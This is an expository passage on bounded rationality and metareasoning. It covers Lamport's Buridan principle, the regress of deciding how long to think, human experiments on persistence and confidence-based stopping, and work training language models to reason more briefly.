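Even a clear cap and default cannot always guarantee a decision by a fixed time. In *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport (1984) argues that nobody can make a discrete decision within a bounded time if it depends on an input with a continuous range of values. The name comes from an old puzzle about an ass that starves halfway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

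Lamport, a computer scientist, restates the puzzle mathematically. Let one bale be at position 0 and the other at position 1. If the ass starts at a bale, it stays there. Suppose its position at any later time is a continuous function of where it started, so a small enough change in the start makes only a small change in the result. Its later position can't jump from 0 to 1 as the starting point moves from one bale to the other, so some starting points must leave the ass between the bales, however long it has had to choose.

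The same argument applies to a driver at a railway crossing with no gate. If he arrives early enough, he crosses before the train, and if he arrives late enough, he waits. Some arrival times in between must leave him on the track when the train comes, perhaps because he starts to cross and then hesitates.

Lamport argues that giving the driver a default, such as stopping whenever he can't decide, only moves the problem back a level, because the driver must then decide whether he is able to decide. A time-out has the same weakness. If a reasoner must act on her conclusion when she reaches it before noon and on a default otherwise, she may reach it so close to noon that she can't tell in time which rule applies. Random disturbances don't remove the difficulty either, since they may push a driver into indecision as well as out of it.

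Changing the problem sometimes helps. A driver who must pass a tree on the left or the right can slow down and stop before reaching it, though he may sit there for a long time. Someone who can't choose between chocolate and vanilla ice cream can have half of each. The software firm could launch to a few customers first. A driver at a railway crossing could decide in advance always to wait for the train, but he would then have to wait even if he arrived an hour before it.

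Computer engineers ran into the problem when they built machines that respond to outside signals. At each instruction, the computer has to determine whether a signal has arrived. If it checks while the signal is still changing, a circuit that should settle at 0 or 5 volts may stay near 2.5, and different parts of the machine may read it differently. It makes little difference whether the computer responds after this instruction or the next, but the intermediate voltage can cause errors. Lamport thinks some early systems probably failed once or twice a week for this reason.

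Engineers reduced the risk by allowing more time, for example by having the computer decide whether to respond after the third instruction from now instead of the current one. In a well-designed circuit, the chance of remaining undecided falls exponentially with time. If each extra nanosecond cut it to a tenth, ten extra nanoseconds would make it ten billion times smaller. A reasoner with a strict deadline can likewise set her cap earlier than the deadline, to leave time to resolve any indecision. This makes failure less likely but can't rule it out.

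Capping the number of steps in a digital computation largely avoids the problem. Whether a program has stopped by step 1,000 depends on stored values that the machine reads only after they have settled at 0 or 1, so the input is not continuous. The problem returns when the program must respond to outside events at a particular time.

Lamport acknowledges that no experiment can prove his principle, because nobody can measure continuity exactly, and a device that fails to decide in a week might still decide within a year. He takes the principle as a warning that decisions can occasionally take much longer than expected. A specially designed test circuit can make a device take milliseconds to reach a decision it normally reaches within a microsecond. Nobody knows whether such indecision has ever killed a driver at a railway crossing, and Lamport points out that accident investigators would be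 unlikely to consider it.

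## Does deciding how long to think start a regress?

A reasoner who caps her thinking by weighing its benefits against the time and effort it takes also spends time and effort on the weighing. If thinking is justified only when it is worth the time and effort, the same applies to the weighing and to any thought about whether to weigh. It seems she must either settle infinitely many questions before she begins or stop at a level she has not justified. Savage suspected that including the time and effort of thinking in decision theory would lead to paradox, and this regress is the obvious candidate for that paradox.

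In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) presents the difficulty as an inconsistency in economics. Economists often explain an imperfect choice by saying that a better one would have taken too much effort to find, but they then assume that the agent used the best possible method of choosing, which is also hard to find. If a flat-hunter is imperfect at choosing flats, it is odd to assume that he is perfect at choosing how to search for them.

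Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) write the regress in symbols in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*. An agent without limits picks the policy π with the highest utility, U(π). An agent that accounts for the effort of evaluating a policy instead maximizes U′(π) = U(π) − C(π), where C(π) is a penalty for that effort. Maximizing U′ is a problem of the same form, and solving it takes effort that U′ leaves out. Subtracting a penalty C′ for that effort gives a third problem of the same form, and so on. They add that each new problem is typically harder than the one before.

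Infinitely many levels need not take infinitely long. If a question takes an hour and each level above it takes a tenth as long as the level below, all the levels together take about 67 minutes. But the reasoner still couldn't work down from the top, because there is no top level.

In practice people do stop deliberating, so Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, takes the problem to be explaining what could make it rational to stop at some finite level. Smith (1991), in *Deciding How to Decide*, asks whether there is a regress problem at all. The answer depends on whether the reasoner is trying to act or to show that she acted rationally. She can act just by following some rule, without first deciding whether to follow it, but to show that she acted rationally she seems to need a reason for the rule as well.

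### How hard metareasoning can be

Conitzer and Sandholm show that the meta-level problem can be hard even when the object-level work is easy. Choosing which site their digging robot should test first is at least as hard as the newspaper's NP-complete problem. This remains true when the robot can evaluate each option in a single step and every option is worth −1, 0 or 1.

In their hardest problem, a reasoner chooses questions to find out what situation she is in. For example, a robot comes to a gap in the floor that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Descending a staircase is worth 2, jumping over a hole 1 and walking away 0. Any mistake destroys the robot, so it walks away unless it is certain. It can check whether it is inside a building, which would prove the gap is a staircase, but half of all staircases are outdoors. It can also drop an object and listen for it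 to land, or check whether there is a way round the gap. Neither of these last two tests can identify the gap alone.

With time for one test, the robot should check for a building, which gives an expected utility of 1/3. With time for two, it should drop an object first. If it hears the object land, it should then check for a building. If it doesn't, it should look for a way round. This gives 5/12, while starting with the building test still gives only 1/3. The robot therefore can't choose its first test well until it knows how many tests it has time for.

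In general, this problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. A good plan has to specify what to do after every possible series of answers, and the number of series grows very quickly.

As with the newspaper's schedule, the difficulty appears only as problems get larger. Conitzer and Sandholm do not consider their results an argument against metareasoning. They recommend looking for methods that are always fast and nearly optimal, and developing algorithms for meta-metareasoning, which would be the next step in the regress.

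### Lipman's hierarchy

Lipman's answer starts from an agent who can take $100 or gamble on a 500-digit number. The gamble pays nothing if the number is prime and $200 otherwise. The agent can see the number, so the right choice follows from what he knows, but he can't tell whether it is prime. Lipman models this by letting him treat both answers as possible, although one is logically impossible, and he treats computation as the elimination of impossible answers.

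The agent now has more than two options, because he can also try to test the number. He may not know how long a test would take or whether his calculator can handle it, so he might first buy a book of algorithms. Each new option brings new uncertainty, and he then has further options for resolving it.

Lipman asks whether this list of options ever reaches a fixed point, where it already includes every way of resolving uncertainty about the options on it. Going through levels 1, 2, 3 and so on is usually not enough. A procedure that performs a computation from level 1, then one from level 2, and so on without end belongs to no finite level, but someone with access to all the levels could follow it. The list therefore has to grow again after infinitely many levels. Lipman proves that it reaches a fixed point if it continues far enough into the transfinite numbers, which extend counting beyond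 infinity. His proof assumes a limit, possibly infinite, on how many aspects of the agent's uncertainty a single computation can resolve.

The finite levels of the hierarchy are enough if every procedure has a maximum number of steps, and each computation has finitely many possible results and resolves finitely many aspects of the uncertainty. The maximum can differ from one procedure to another. Lipman thought it artificial to impose a single maximum on all procedures when there is no deadline, since there is usually time for one more computation.

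The economist, not the agent, has to think through this hierarchy to describe the agent's options completely. The economist then assumes that the agent picks the option he perceives as best. Lipman thereby shows that economists can consistently explain imperfect choices as the result of the available method that the agent considers best. But this is a weak standard of rationality, because the agent's perceptions may be badly wrong. For example, someone who spends a week choosing a bottle of vinegar meets the standard if he believes the choice is worth that much time.

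Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, doubts that real agents face such a problem, because each level takes more effort than the last and further levels soon bring little benefit. He also points out that the limiting problem may have no acceptable solution. In Philippe Mongin's version, for instance, a solution exists only if the agent would do the same thing whatever the state of the world, which would usually mean ignoring evidence.

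Someone unsure which decision theory is correct faces a similar regress, because she may also be unsure which theory to use to resolve that doubt. Trammell (2021), in *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*, also proposes a solution based on fixed points.

### Judging the whole program

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid the hierarchy by asking for the best program that an agent's machine can run, given the situations the agent will encounter. They call an agent with such a program bounded optimal. They interpret Good's Type II rationality as instead requiring the best combination of thought and action for each decision separately. A chess program would then have to examine whichever positions lead to the best move it could find in the time available. Working out which positions those are could take much longer than examining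 them, so no program could meet this requirement in general.

In their model, each machine can run only finitely many programs, so at least one program must do as well as any other and therefore meet the standard.

Suppose a delivery robot will make 1,000 decisions and loses 1 point for each second of thought. One program thinks for a second about every decision and earns 5 points each time, for a net of 4. Another spends an extra second estimating how long to think. It earns 5.5 points per decision, for a net of 3.5. The simpler program therefore scores 500 points more over the robot's lifetime. The designer makes this comparison in advance, so the robot never has to. If the designer's work counts as a loss of 200 points, the simpler program makes up for it after 400 decisions.

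The regress now applies to the designer, who must decide how long to look for a better program. This is less of a problem because the results of one search can be used for many decisions. Someone who sets a rule for her own thinking can do the same by choosing it at a quiet moment and using it for years. Bounded optimality also doesn't require anyone to know that the program is the best one. Russell and Subramanian prove that it is for some simple machines, using automated mail sorting as an example, but most agents have no such proof.

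A program that is best on average may still do badly on a particular occasion. Russell and Subramanian compare their approach to the move in ethics from judging individual acts to judging general rules. Critics of this move ask why anyone should follow a rule when breaking it would clearly do more good. A simple robot has no such choice because it can't notice the exception. A person sometimes notices it, and then she has to decide whether reconsidering the rule is worth the effort.

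### Making the top level cheap

Another way to stop the regress is to make the highest level of thinking so quick that thinking about it would be pointless. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, divide an agent's time into three parts, t = tₑ + tₘ + tₘₘ. The agent spends tₑ solving the problem, tₘ planning how to solve it, and tₘₘ deciding how to divide its time. Horvitz and Breese work out the formula for the best division in advance. The agent only has to insert a few numbers, so tₘₘ is a small constant.

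In their simplest example, the agent does no planning and only decides when to stop. After t seconds its answer is worth 1 − e^(−0.1t), and each second of delay subtracts 0.04. It should stop after 9.16 seconds, when its net gain is 0.23. If each second subtracts 0.08, it should stop after 2.23 seconds, for a net gain of 0.02.

Applying the formula takes a hundredth of a second, which uses up less than 0.2% of the net gain in the first case and about 4% in the second. If delay reduced the net gain by 0.1 or more per second, the agent should act immediately, and the time spent applying the formula would be wasted.

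An agent can benefit from planning for much longer than that. Suppose a task takes 23 seconds without planning, and each second of planning increases the agent's working speed by a fifth of its original value. The agent does best to plan for 5.7 seconds and then work for 10.7, for a total of about 16.4. If it planned for 20 seconds, it would need 24.6 in all, which is longer than with no planning.

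Higher levels also soon stop being worthwhile for a more general reason, which is that each one takes time and can add only a limited amount. Thinking about which cap to use can't gain a reasoner more than the best cap would gain over her usual one. If the agent in the stopping example always stopped after 5 seconds, it would gain 0.19 instead of 0.23 when each second of delay costs 0.04. Finding a better stopping time is therefore worth at most one second of delay, and deciding whether to look for one can't be worth more than that. This argument assumes that the stakes are limited, and a reasoner who relies on it needs some idea of how good her usual cap is.

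The formula also depends on knowing how answers improve with time, and an agent that is wrong about this can't discover its mistake by applying the formula more carefully.

People can learn low-effort stopping rules through experience or upbringing, without deriving a formula. Thorstad describes an increasingly popular view that people control their thinking mainly through feelings that arise as they think, such as a sense that an answer is right. Someone who stops because an answer feels right does not first have to decide whether to trust the feeling.

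The philosopher Jon Elster proposed that a reasoner should decide at some level to stop deliberating and satisfice. Thorstad replies that satisficing requires an aspiration level, an order of search and a way of adjusting the aspiration, and people often deliberate about all of these. This is a good objection to satisficing by deliberate choice, but it has less force against satisficing out of habit. A habit ends the regress because the reasoner doesn't choose it at the time, though this doesn't show that the habit is good.

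A rule learned in one setting may fail in another, especially if someone can exploit it. Ortega and colleagues have their agent examine options in random order, partly because an opponent could arrange the options to defeat a fixed order.

Their own answer to the regress removes the choice of when to stop. The agent tries to maximize U until it unexpectedly runs out of resources, then uses the policy it has reached. To an observer, the agent seems to have weighed utility against the resources used by thinking, but it never calculated those resources. This describes a person whom a colleague calls away in the middle of a problem, but a person who isn't interrupted still has to decide when to stop.

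### Thorstad's two paradoxes

The regress is one of Thorstad's two paradoxes of bounded rationality. The other, which he calls the problem of rational irrationality, is that a rational way of deciding can lead to an act that looks irrational. Suppose a traveller decides to take the first hotel room that costs under $150, is within five miles of her conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. She rejects an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, then books a barely adequate one for almost $150. Her method may have been a sensible way to save effort, but she had more reason to book the room she rejected.

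The economist Frank Knight accepted the paradox in 1921. He wrote that when deliberation is more trouble than it is worth, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". Most theorists of bounded rationality have instead followed Simon, who held that behaviour is procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. On this view, the traveller's booking is rational because she used a rational method to choose it.

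Thorstad objects that this view gives the same verdict on people's answers, their reasoning and their control of their thinking, when these can deserve different verdicts. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. They take longer over such puzzles than over versions without a tempting wrong answer, and feel less sure of their answers, which suggests that they monitor their own thinking reasonably well. Checking every quick answer would take too much effort, so a sensible policy lets some mistakes through. Thorstad concludes that their control of their thinking can be rational even when their reasoning and answer are not.

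Another response is to lower the standard, so that an act is rational if it is good enough. Thorstad argues that this would permit too much. For example, a home-seller with a satisfactory offer could rationally turn down a higher one that involved no extra delay or risk. Lowering the standard also wouldn't explain why people withdraw their answers once someone shows them their mistake.

Thorstad's own solution, level separation, is to assess each level separately by the same demanding standard. A booking is rational if no other booking has a higher expected utility, and a method of deciding is rational if no other method does. The time and effort spent thinking count only in the second assessment. So the traveller used a rational method but made an irrational booking. Likewise, the manager in the earlier software launch example could have been right to stop the investigation on Thursday but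 wrong to launch with a 10% chance of a fault.

Level separation also changes the regress, because each level's problem has its own answer and nobody has to solve them all together. The reasoner has one problem about what to do, another about how to decide, and perhaps a third about how to choose a method. She faces only the problems in which she has options she can act on, which probably means the first few levels. At higher levels the best option may be to do nothing, since twelfth-order deliberation, for instance, would take too much effort and be too unreliable to be worth starting.

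One difficulty is that the reasoner can't follow all the verdicts at once. The traveller can't use the quick method and also be sure of booking the best room. If every way of avoiding the mistake would have been worse for her than the mistake, calling her booking irrational doesn't give her a better option. The verdict does still explain why she should change her booking if a friend tells her about the better room before she pays.

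Thorstad also argues from blame. A mother who is preoccupied with urgent bills borrows too much, and her family loses its home. He thinks her family can blame her for taking the loan, and concludes that taking it was irrational even if her way of dividing her attention was rational. This argument is less convincing than the one from the bat-and-ball problem, because her family could regret the loan without blaming her for it.

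### Following a rule without being able to justify it

If a reasoner had to justify every rule before following it, she could never begin, because she would need rules to justify the first one. Nobody meets this demand, so it can't distinguish good reasoners from bad ones. A more reasonable test is whether the rule works well for someone with her limits.

Performing well may not be enough to make a rule rational, however. Suppose two students give up on a homework problem after ten minutes, and ten minutes is the best limit for both. One settled on that limit through years of homework, while the other drew the number from a hat. Their rules perform equally well, so bounded optimality gives no reason to prefer one to the other. But the experienced student would probably have settled on a different limit if ten minutes had worked badly, while the other student was just lucky. It seems right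 to call the experienced student's rule rational even if she has forgotten how she acquired it and can't defend it.

A rule can therefore be rational even if the reasoner can't justify it, provided that its past results helped to shape it and she has no good evidence against it. Both conditions are matters of degree. If she starts a course with much harder problems, her experience supports the ten-minute limit less. If she then finds that she usually sees the solution a few minutes after giving up, she should allow herself more time, even if she can't work out exactly how much.

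## How do people and machines behave when thinking is limited?

People learn from experience, sometimes within minutes, how long to keep trying. They are better at learning to be patient than to give up. Language models can learn to reason more briefly if their training penalizes length, but they may still not stop when they should.

### Giving up a wait of unknown length

Experimenters can study persistence most cleanly by having people wait instead of think, because they can then control when each wait ends. McGuire and Kable tested 40 people in a New Jersey shopping mall (*Time-interval statistics adaptively modulate decision makers' willingness to wait for delayed outcomes*, 2011). Participants watched a light on a screen and earned 15 cents if they waited until it went out. They could also give up at any moment, take 1 cent and move on to the next light, which came on two seconds later.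 They had ten minutes to earn as much as they could and were not told how long the lights would last.

For half the participants, a light was equally likely to last any time from 0 to 12 seconds. The hazard rate then rises over time, since a light that has lasted 8 seconds is certain to pay within the next 4. The other half faced a heavy-tailed distribution, with half the lights lasting less than 3.6 seconds but a quarter lasting between about 16 and 90. In this case the hazard rate falls, so a person who has waited a while should expect a longer remaining wait than she did at the start.

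McGuire and Kable calculate the earnings from any fixed cap of t seconds. Let p be the share of lights that pay by then, and τ the average length of those lights. The person earns 15p + (1 − p) cents per light and spends τp + t(1 − p) + 2 seconds on it. Dividing the first amount by the second and multiplying by 600 seconds gives her total. For three simple policies, the formula gives roughly these results:

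| Policy | Uniform waits | Heavy-tailed waits |
|---|---|---|
| Give up at once | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Give up after 2 seconds | $5.20 | $11.40 |
| Never give up | $11.25 | $6.00 |

With heavy-tailed waits, the two-second cap makes her abandon 60% of the lights, but she gets through about 173 instead of 40. A fifth of the lights she abandons would have paid within another two seconds, but waiting those extra two seconds every time would lower her total to about $10.90. With uniform waits, the same cap makes her earn less than half of what she could have.

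The uniform group earned a median of $10.69, and 12 of its 20 participants came within a dollar of the maximum. The heavy-tailed group earned a median of only $7.29, although it could have earned as much. Its participants did learn to give up sooner, and the two groups began to diverge within about the first minute. Over the first 11 seconds of a wait, the median participant was willing to wait an average of 9.73 seconds in the uniform group and 3.34 seconds in the heavy-tailed group.

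The heavy-tailed group may have lost money by being inconsistent as well as by being slow to learn. An average of 3.34 seconds looks close to the best cap, which lies between about 1.4 and 3.4 seconds, but someone who waited to the end for three lights in ten and gave up on the rest at once would have nearly the same average and would earn only about $5.30. The group also had a harder lesson to learn. McGuire and Kable point out that a person who waits to the end finds out exactly how long the light lasted, while a person who gives up learns only that it would have lasted longer.

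Later work found a similar response to the distribution of waits. In *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence*, participants facing heavy-tailed waits were 4.25 times as likely to give up at any given moment as they were with uniform waits. Drinks with calories also made people give up sooner when the waits were uniform, by a factor of 1.26, although the drinks were unrelated to how long the waits would be. *Test-retest reliability of task-based measures of voluntary persistence* reports large differences between individuals in how long they initially persist and how readily they adjust.

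Someone who starts waiting for a large reward and then settles for a small one that was available all along seems to have reversed her choice, and this is often blamed on weak will. *Rational Temporal Predictions Can Underlie Apparent Failures to Delay Gratification* argues that her preferences may have been stable throughout. If she did not know how long the wait would be, the time she has already waited can be a good reason to lower her estimate of what further waiting is worth. This defence works only when the hazard rate falls, or when she has good grounds for thinking it does, so it does not apply to a participant who gave up on a uniform light after 8 seconds.

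### Settling for less confidence

A person waiting for a light can use only the elapsed time to decide when to stop, but a person solving a problem can also consider how confident she is in her best answer so far. In the classic psychological model, she sets a target, such as 80% confidence, and keeps thinking until she reaches it.

People are usually less confident in their slow answers than in their quick ones, and they stop thinking even when they can't reach the confidence they were aiming for. Both findings contradict the model in which a person thinks until her confidence reaches a fixed target. Under that model, she should end with about the same confidence whether she took ten seconds or two minutes, and she should never stop if she can't reach the target.

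Ackerman (2013), in *A Metacognitive Stopping Rule for Problem Solving*, proposed the diminishing criterion model, in which the target falls as time passes. To test it, she gave 44 undergraduates word puzzles. Each puzzle showed three words, such as "pine", "crab" and "sauce", and asked for a fourth that goes with all of them (here "apple"). The students rated their confidence after three seconds, then every 15 seconds, and again when they answered.

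Students' confidence tended to rise while they worked on a puzzle, but the longer they took in total, the lower their final confidence was. Ackerman sorted each student's puzzles into four groups by how long they took. In one of the two experimental conditions, students' final confidence on the slowest group averaged 33%. Their initial confidence on the second-fastest group was also 33% on average, but they kept thinking about those puzzles. After a long search, they were therefore willing to accept a level of confidence that had not satisfied them at the start.

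A careful reasoner would sometimes choose a falling target. In the earlier example, a right answer is worth 10 and each hour of thought reduces the payoff by 1. The line of thought has an even chance of ever finishing, and if it does finish, its duration is exponentially distributed with a mean of one hour. Suppose the reasoner already has a guess with probability c of being right, and finishing would give her the right answer for certain. If c has no effect on her chance of finishing, another moment's thought is worthwhile only while 10 × (1 − c) times the hazard rate is greater than 1. After t hours, she should submit her guess if c is at least 0.9 − 0.1eᵗ. This target is 80% at the start, 63% after one hour and 16% after two. It reaches zero after 2.2 hours, when she should submit whatever guess she has.

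The calculation produces both a falling target and a time limit, as does the later version of Ackerman's model. This similarity does not show that the students thought for the right length of time. To show that, we would need to know what an answer was worth to them and how quickly they were likely to improve on it.

A rival explanation is that people use time as a clue to difficulty, so a quick answer feels more certain than one that takes two minutes. Ackerman objects that confidence would then follow time very closely, whereas the correlations are moderate, around −0.4 in one well-known case. The rise in confidence during a puzzle is also evidence against the idea that time simply lowers confidence. But the two explanations are compatible, since a person might lower her target because she has noticed that the problem is hard.

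In a second experiment, Ackerman gave 40 students 12 problems with tempting wrong answers, including the bat-and-ball puzzle described earlier. Confidence was higher overall than with the word puzzles, but it was again lower for slow answers. In these problems, confidence in a quick answer is a poor guide to accuracy, so stopping as soon as confidence is high will often lead to a wrong answer.

### Giving up without an answer

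Half of the students in each experiment also had a "don't know" button. The button did not remove the slow, doubtful answers; it would have if people had a fixed standard for what they were willing to submit. With the word puzzles, 19 of the 22 students used it, but they still submitted low-confidence answers after long searches. With the misleading problems, only 6 of 20 used it.

The students were also slow to press the "don't know" button. On the word puzzles, they took 57 seconds on average to press it, significantly longer than they took to give an answer. The average response time was 29 seconds with the button and 42 without it. Some of that difference may not be time saved, because the slowest puzzles could have become "don't knows" and dropped out of the average.

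Ackerman (2026), in *It's Time to Opt Out*, extended the earlier model with a rule for giving up. A person now stops when her confidence reaches the falling target, when her time runs out, or when her confidence drops below a floor and she concludes that further thought is hopeless. If the target falls to the floor, she has to stop at that point whatever her confidence is, because every level is either high enough to submit or low enough to give up, whereas a fixed target doesn't guarantee this.

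Ackerman ran three experiments with a total of 596 people to test whether the minimum confidence people require before answering changes with time. In the first, participants completed multiple-choice verbal analogies such as "chick is to hen as calf is to …". They gained 2 points for a right answer, lost 2 for a wrong one, and scored nothing if they opted out. An answer with probability p of being right is worth 4p − 2 points on average, so they should have opted out whenever p was below one half.

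People judged fairly well which answers to withhold. The three groups that had this option used it on 13% to 15% of the analogies. Only 30% to 37% of the withheld answers were right, so submitting them would have lost an average of 0.5 to 0.8 points per answer. Ackerman could compare two of the groups with people who had to submit every answer. Those two groups got 74% and 77% of their submitted answers right, compared with 66% for the people without the option.

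Participants in those two groups avoided wrong answers by opting out, but only after spending more time than they did on a typical answer. They took 17 and 20 seconds over the analogies they gave up on, compared with 12 and 13 seconds over the ones they submitted. Ackerman cites a 1981 study by Sam Glucksberg and Michael McCloskey, who concluded that people say "don't know" quickly if a first search of memory finds nothing relevant, and slowly if it finds relevant facts that don't settle the question. A line of thought that produces promising material but no answer is therefore especially likely to hold a person's attention.

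Ackerman reports that the floor stays at about the same level however long a person has been thinking. In the three groups, the average correlation between time and confidence for withheld answers was 0.10, 0.03 and −0.06, none of which differs significantly from zero. This counts against two plausible ideas, that people become less willing to give up over time because they hate to waste the effort they have already made, and that they become more willing because progress is too slow.

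However, the evidence is weaker than it looks. Someone who opts out of 13% of about 30 analogies provides only about four cases for calculating a correlation. The individual correlations varied widely, so an average near zero could conceal people whose floors rise and people whose floors fall. Participants also had to choose an answer and rate it before they could opt out, so nobody could give up on an analogy partway through. A pilot study with 126 people found no significant difference in how often they opted out when they didn't have to answer first.

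People withhold more answers when the penalty for being wrong is larger, though perhaps not as many as they should. In a 1996 experiment that Ackerman describes, Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith gave people 1 point for a right answer and took away either 1 or 10 for a wrong one. The larger penalty raises the confidence a person should need before answering from 50% to 91%, but the share of answers that people withheld rose only from 39% to 45%. They may have underreacted, or they may have had few answers with confidence between 50% and 91%.

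### Deciding from very few samples

People make some decisions after very little thought. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) begin *One and Done?* with the observation that human judgements in many tasks come close to those of an ideal reasoner who weighs all the evidence by Bayes' rule. This is puzzling because people often seem to base a decision on only one or a few samples from the probabilities that such a reasoner would calculate.

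Taking a sample means imagining one way things might turn out, with likelier outcomes coming to mind more often. Suppose someone's evidence makes rain 70% likely. If she imagines a single afternoon and packs for the weather she imagined, she will prepare for rain on 70% of such days and be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. If she always prepared for rain, she would be right 70% of the time.

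The loss from using only a few samples is smaller when averaged over a wide range of decisions, because many of them are easy. In a long series of choices between two options, suppose the probability that the first option is right is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A random guess is right half the time, and a choice based on one sample is right 66.7% of the time. Following the majority of three samples raises this to 70%, and of five to 71.4%. Unlimited samples would raise it only to 75%, so the first sample provides two-thirds of the possible improvement over guessing.

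How many samples a person should take before deciding depends on how long the rest of the decision takes. Suppose she wants to make as many right decisions per hour as possible, and the rest of each decision takes F times as long as one sample. She does best to guess without sampling when F is below 3, to take one sample when F is between 3 and 39, and to take more when F is above 39. By this reckoning, it is sensible to choose a supermarket queue after one glance, but not a house.

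The calculation assumes that every mistake is equally bad. A person who imagines only one outcome will usually miss a rare disaster, and sampling extreme outcomes more often can compensate for this.

### How close do people come to the best strategy?

So far, the experiments show that people adjust their thinking in sensible directions, but they don't show how much people lose by adjusting imperfectly. In *Beyond bounded rationality*, Lieder (2018) tried to measure this loss. He calls a strategy resource-rational if it makes the best possible use of a mind's limited time and computing power, and he estimates that human decisions are on average at most 88% as resource-rational as they could be.

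The estimate comes from games in which a person chooses among several bets. Each bet's payoff depends on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn, and the player has to uncover the payoffs one at a time. Lieder's *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality* describes an example in which the highest possible payoff is 25 cents and each look costs the equivalent of 1 cent. A computer program searched for the best way to play. When one colour was much likelier than the rest and the stakes were low, it found the simple rule of looking only at the payoffs for that colour and taking the first bet that pays at least about 16 cents.

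This rule is Simon's satisficing, with the aspiration level calculated instead of assumed. Once a person has found 16 cents, another look can gain her at most 9 cents and usually gains her nothing. Lieder had not come across the rule before the program produced it. In a later experiment, people used it very often in the games it suited.

The 88% figure may overstate how well people do, because it compares them with the best strategies that the program found, and better ones may exist. It also applies to small gambles in which people know the price of each look. People considering a job offer rarely know how much they would lose by thinking for another ten minutes, and these games don't measure how well people do without that knowledge.

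Lieder argues that some well-known errors result from a sensible way of saving time. When people estimate a quantity, their estimates are biased toward a number they already had in mind, an effect called anchoring. In his model, a person starts from that number, adjusts it step by step, and stops when the expected reduction in error no longer justifies the time, which is usually before they have adjusted enough. The model predicts that the bias will grow when time is penalized more heavily and shrink when errors are, and two experiments confirmed both predictions.

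In three experiments, people's habits of thought improved with practice. Those who began by thinking too little learned to think more, and those who began by thinking too much learned to think less. Such learning depends on feedback, so people are probably bad at judging when to stop thinking about problems that give little of it. For example, someone who puzzles over free will for a year doesn't find out whether six months would have been enough.

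### Training a language model to reason less

Language models generate text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Many now generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and since every token takes computing time, their developers face the same trade-off between effort and accuracy. A user can limit the reasoning in advance, but a fixed limit allows as many tokens for "What is 7 × 8?" as for a hard proof.

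De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, trained models to adjust the length of their reasoning to the question, with a reward based on the value of computation. For a question x with correct answer y, a chain of reasoning z containing l tokens earns

log P(y | x, z) − log P(y | x) − 0.1 × l

The first two terms measure how much the chain raises the model's probability of the correct answer. The last term penalizes length. With natural logarithms, ten more tokens offset their penalty only if they make the correct answer about 2.7 times as probable.

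That is a large penalty. A chain that raises the probability from 20% to 80% gains 1.39, which offsets the penalty for fewer than 14 tokens. Even a chain that made the model certain would gain only 1.61. The value of perfect information limits deliberation in the same way.

The trained models nevertheless generated around 150 tokens per question. This is possible because the training compares chains only with one another, without checking whether the best one is worth its length. For each question, the model generates four chains. The procedure discards those that score below the average for that question and trains the model to imitate the rest, so a long chain can be kept if the other three are worse. The process runs for five rounds.

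De Sabbata and colleagues trained two small models from Meta, with about 3 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on questions about school science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. The main rival method, STaR, also trains a model on its own chains of reasoning, but keeps every chain that leads to a correct answer, however long it is. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens and a rescaled accuracy score.

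| Method | Smaller model: tokens | Smaller model: score | Larger model: tokens | Larger model: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 0 | 33.5 | 0 | 45.8 |
| Reasoning without extra training | 262 | 34.8 | 254 | 56.4 |
| STaR | 223 | 47.4 | 215 | 61.9 |
| Training with the length penalty | 171 | 50.1 | 146 | 63.5 |

The length penalty cut token use by 23% in the smaller model and 32% in the larger one, compared with STaR. Scores were slightly higher, but the margins of error overlap, so the safest conclusion is that shorter reasoning didn't lower them. The first two rows show that reasoning helps little when a model can't use it well. Before training, the smaller model generated 262 tokens per question and scored barely higher than when it answered immediately.

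De Sabbata and colleagues also checked whether the models had learned to adapt their reasoning to a question's difficulty or just to write less. They classed a question as easy if the untrained model could answer it immediately, and as hard otherwise. After training with the length penalty, the smaller model's reasoning was up to 50% shorter on easy questions than on hard ones. Some questions were probably classed as easy only because the untrained model guessed correctly, which would make the real difference larger. Meta's own general-purpose versions of the same models did not usefully adjust the length of their reasoning.

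A model trained like this learns a habit for how long to think, like the experienced student's ten-minute limit on homework. It can't calculate the value of computation when it answers a question, because the formula requires the correct answer, which only the trainers have. The habit is reliable only to the extent that later questions resemble the training questions.

### When more reasoning makes things worse

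Longer reasoning can also reduce accuracy. Suppose that each time a reasoner rechecks her answer, she has a 5% chance of replacing a right answer with a wrong one and a 10% chance of replacing a wrong answer with a right one. Repeated checking moves her accuracy towards 10/(5 + 10), or 67%, whatever it was at first. Checking therefore helps on hard questions, where she begins at 50%. But on easy questions, where she begins at 80%, the first check lowers her accuracy to 78%, and ten checks lower it to 69%. Limiting her checks on easy questions would improve her answers as well as save time.

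Meta's general-purpose versions fit this pattern only loosely. The larger one generated 85% more tokens than the model trained with the length penalty and scored no higher, at 60.9. The smaller one generated 52% more than its counterpart and scored slightly higher, at 53.2. These versions differ from the others in much more than length, so it is unclear from these figures whether the extra reasoning helped or harmed them.

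A monitor could prompt a model for a provisional answer every hundred tokens and end the reasoning when three in a row agree. This saves the time the model would spend confirming an answer it already has. But the rule is short-sighted, like the myopic monitors in route planning, and will stop too early on problems where a tempting wrong answer comes first and the right one takes a long calculation. With the bat-and-ball puzzle, for example, all three provisional answers might be 10 cents, when the correct answer is 5 cents.

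A question may also leave out information the reasoner needs. If someone asks how long a train takes to reach Lyon at 200 kilometres an hour but doesn't say where it starts, reasoning can't supply the distance. A reasoner with a fixed confidence target, as in the classic psychological model, would go on forever. One with a floor could give up, if she treats her lack of progress as evidence about the question rather than as a lack of effort.

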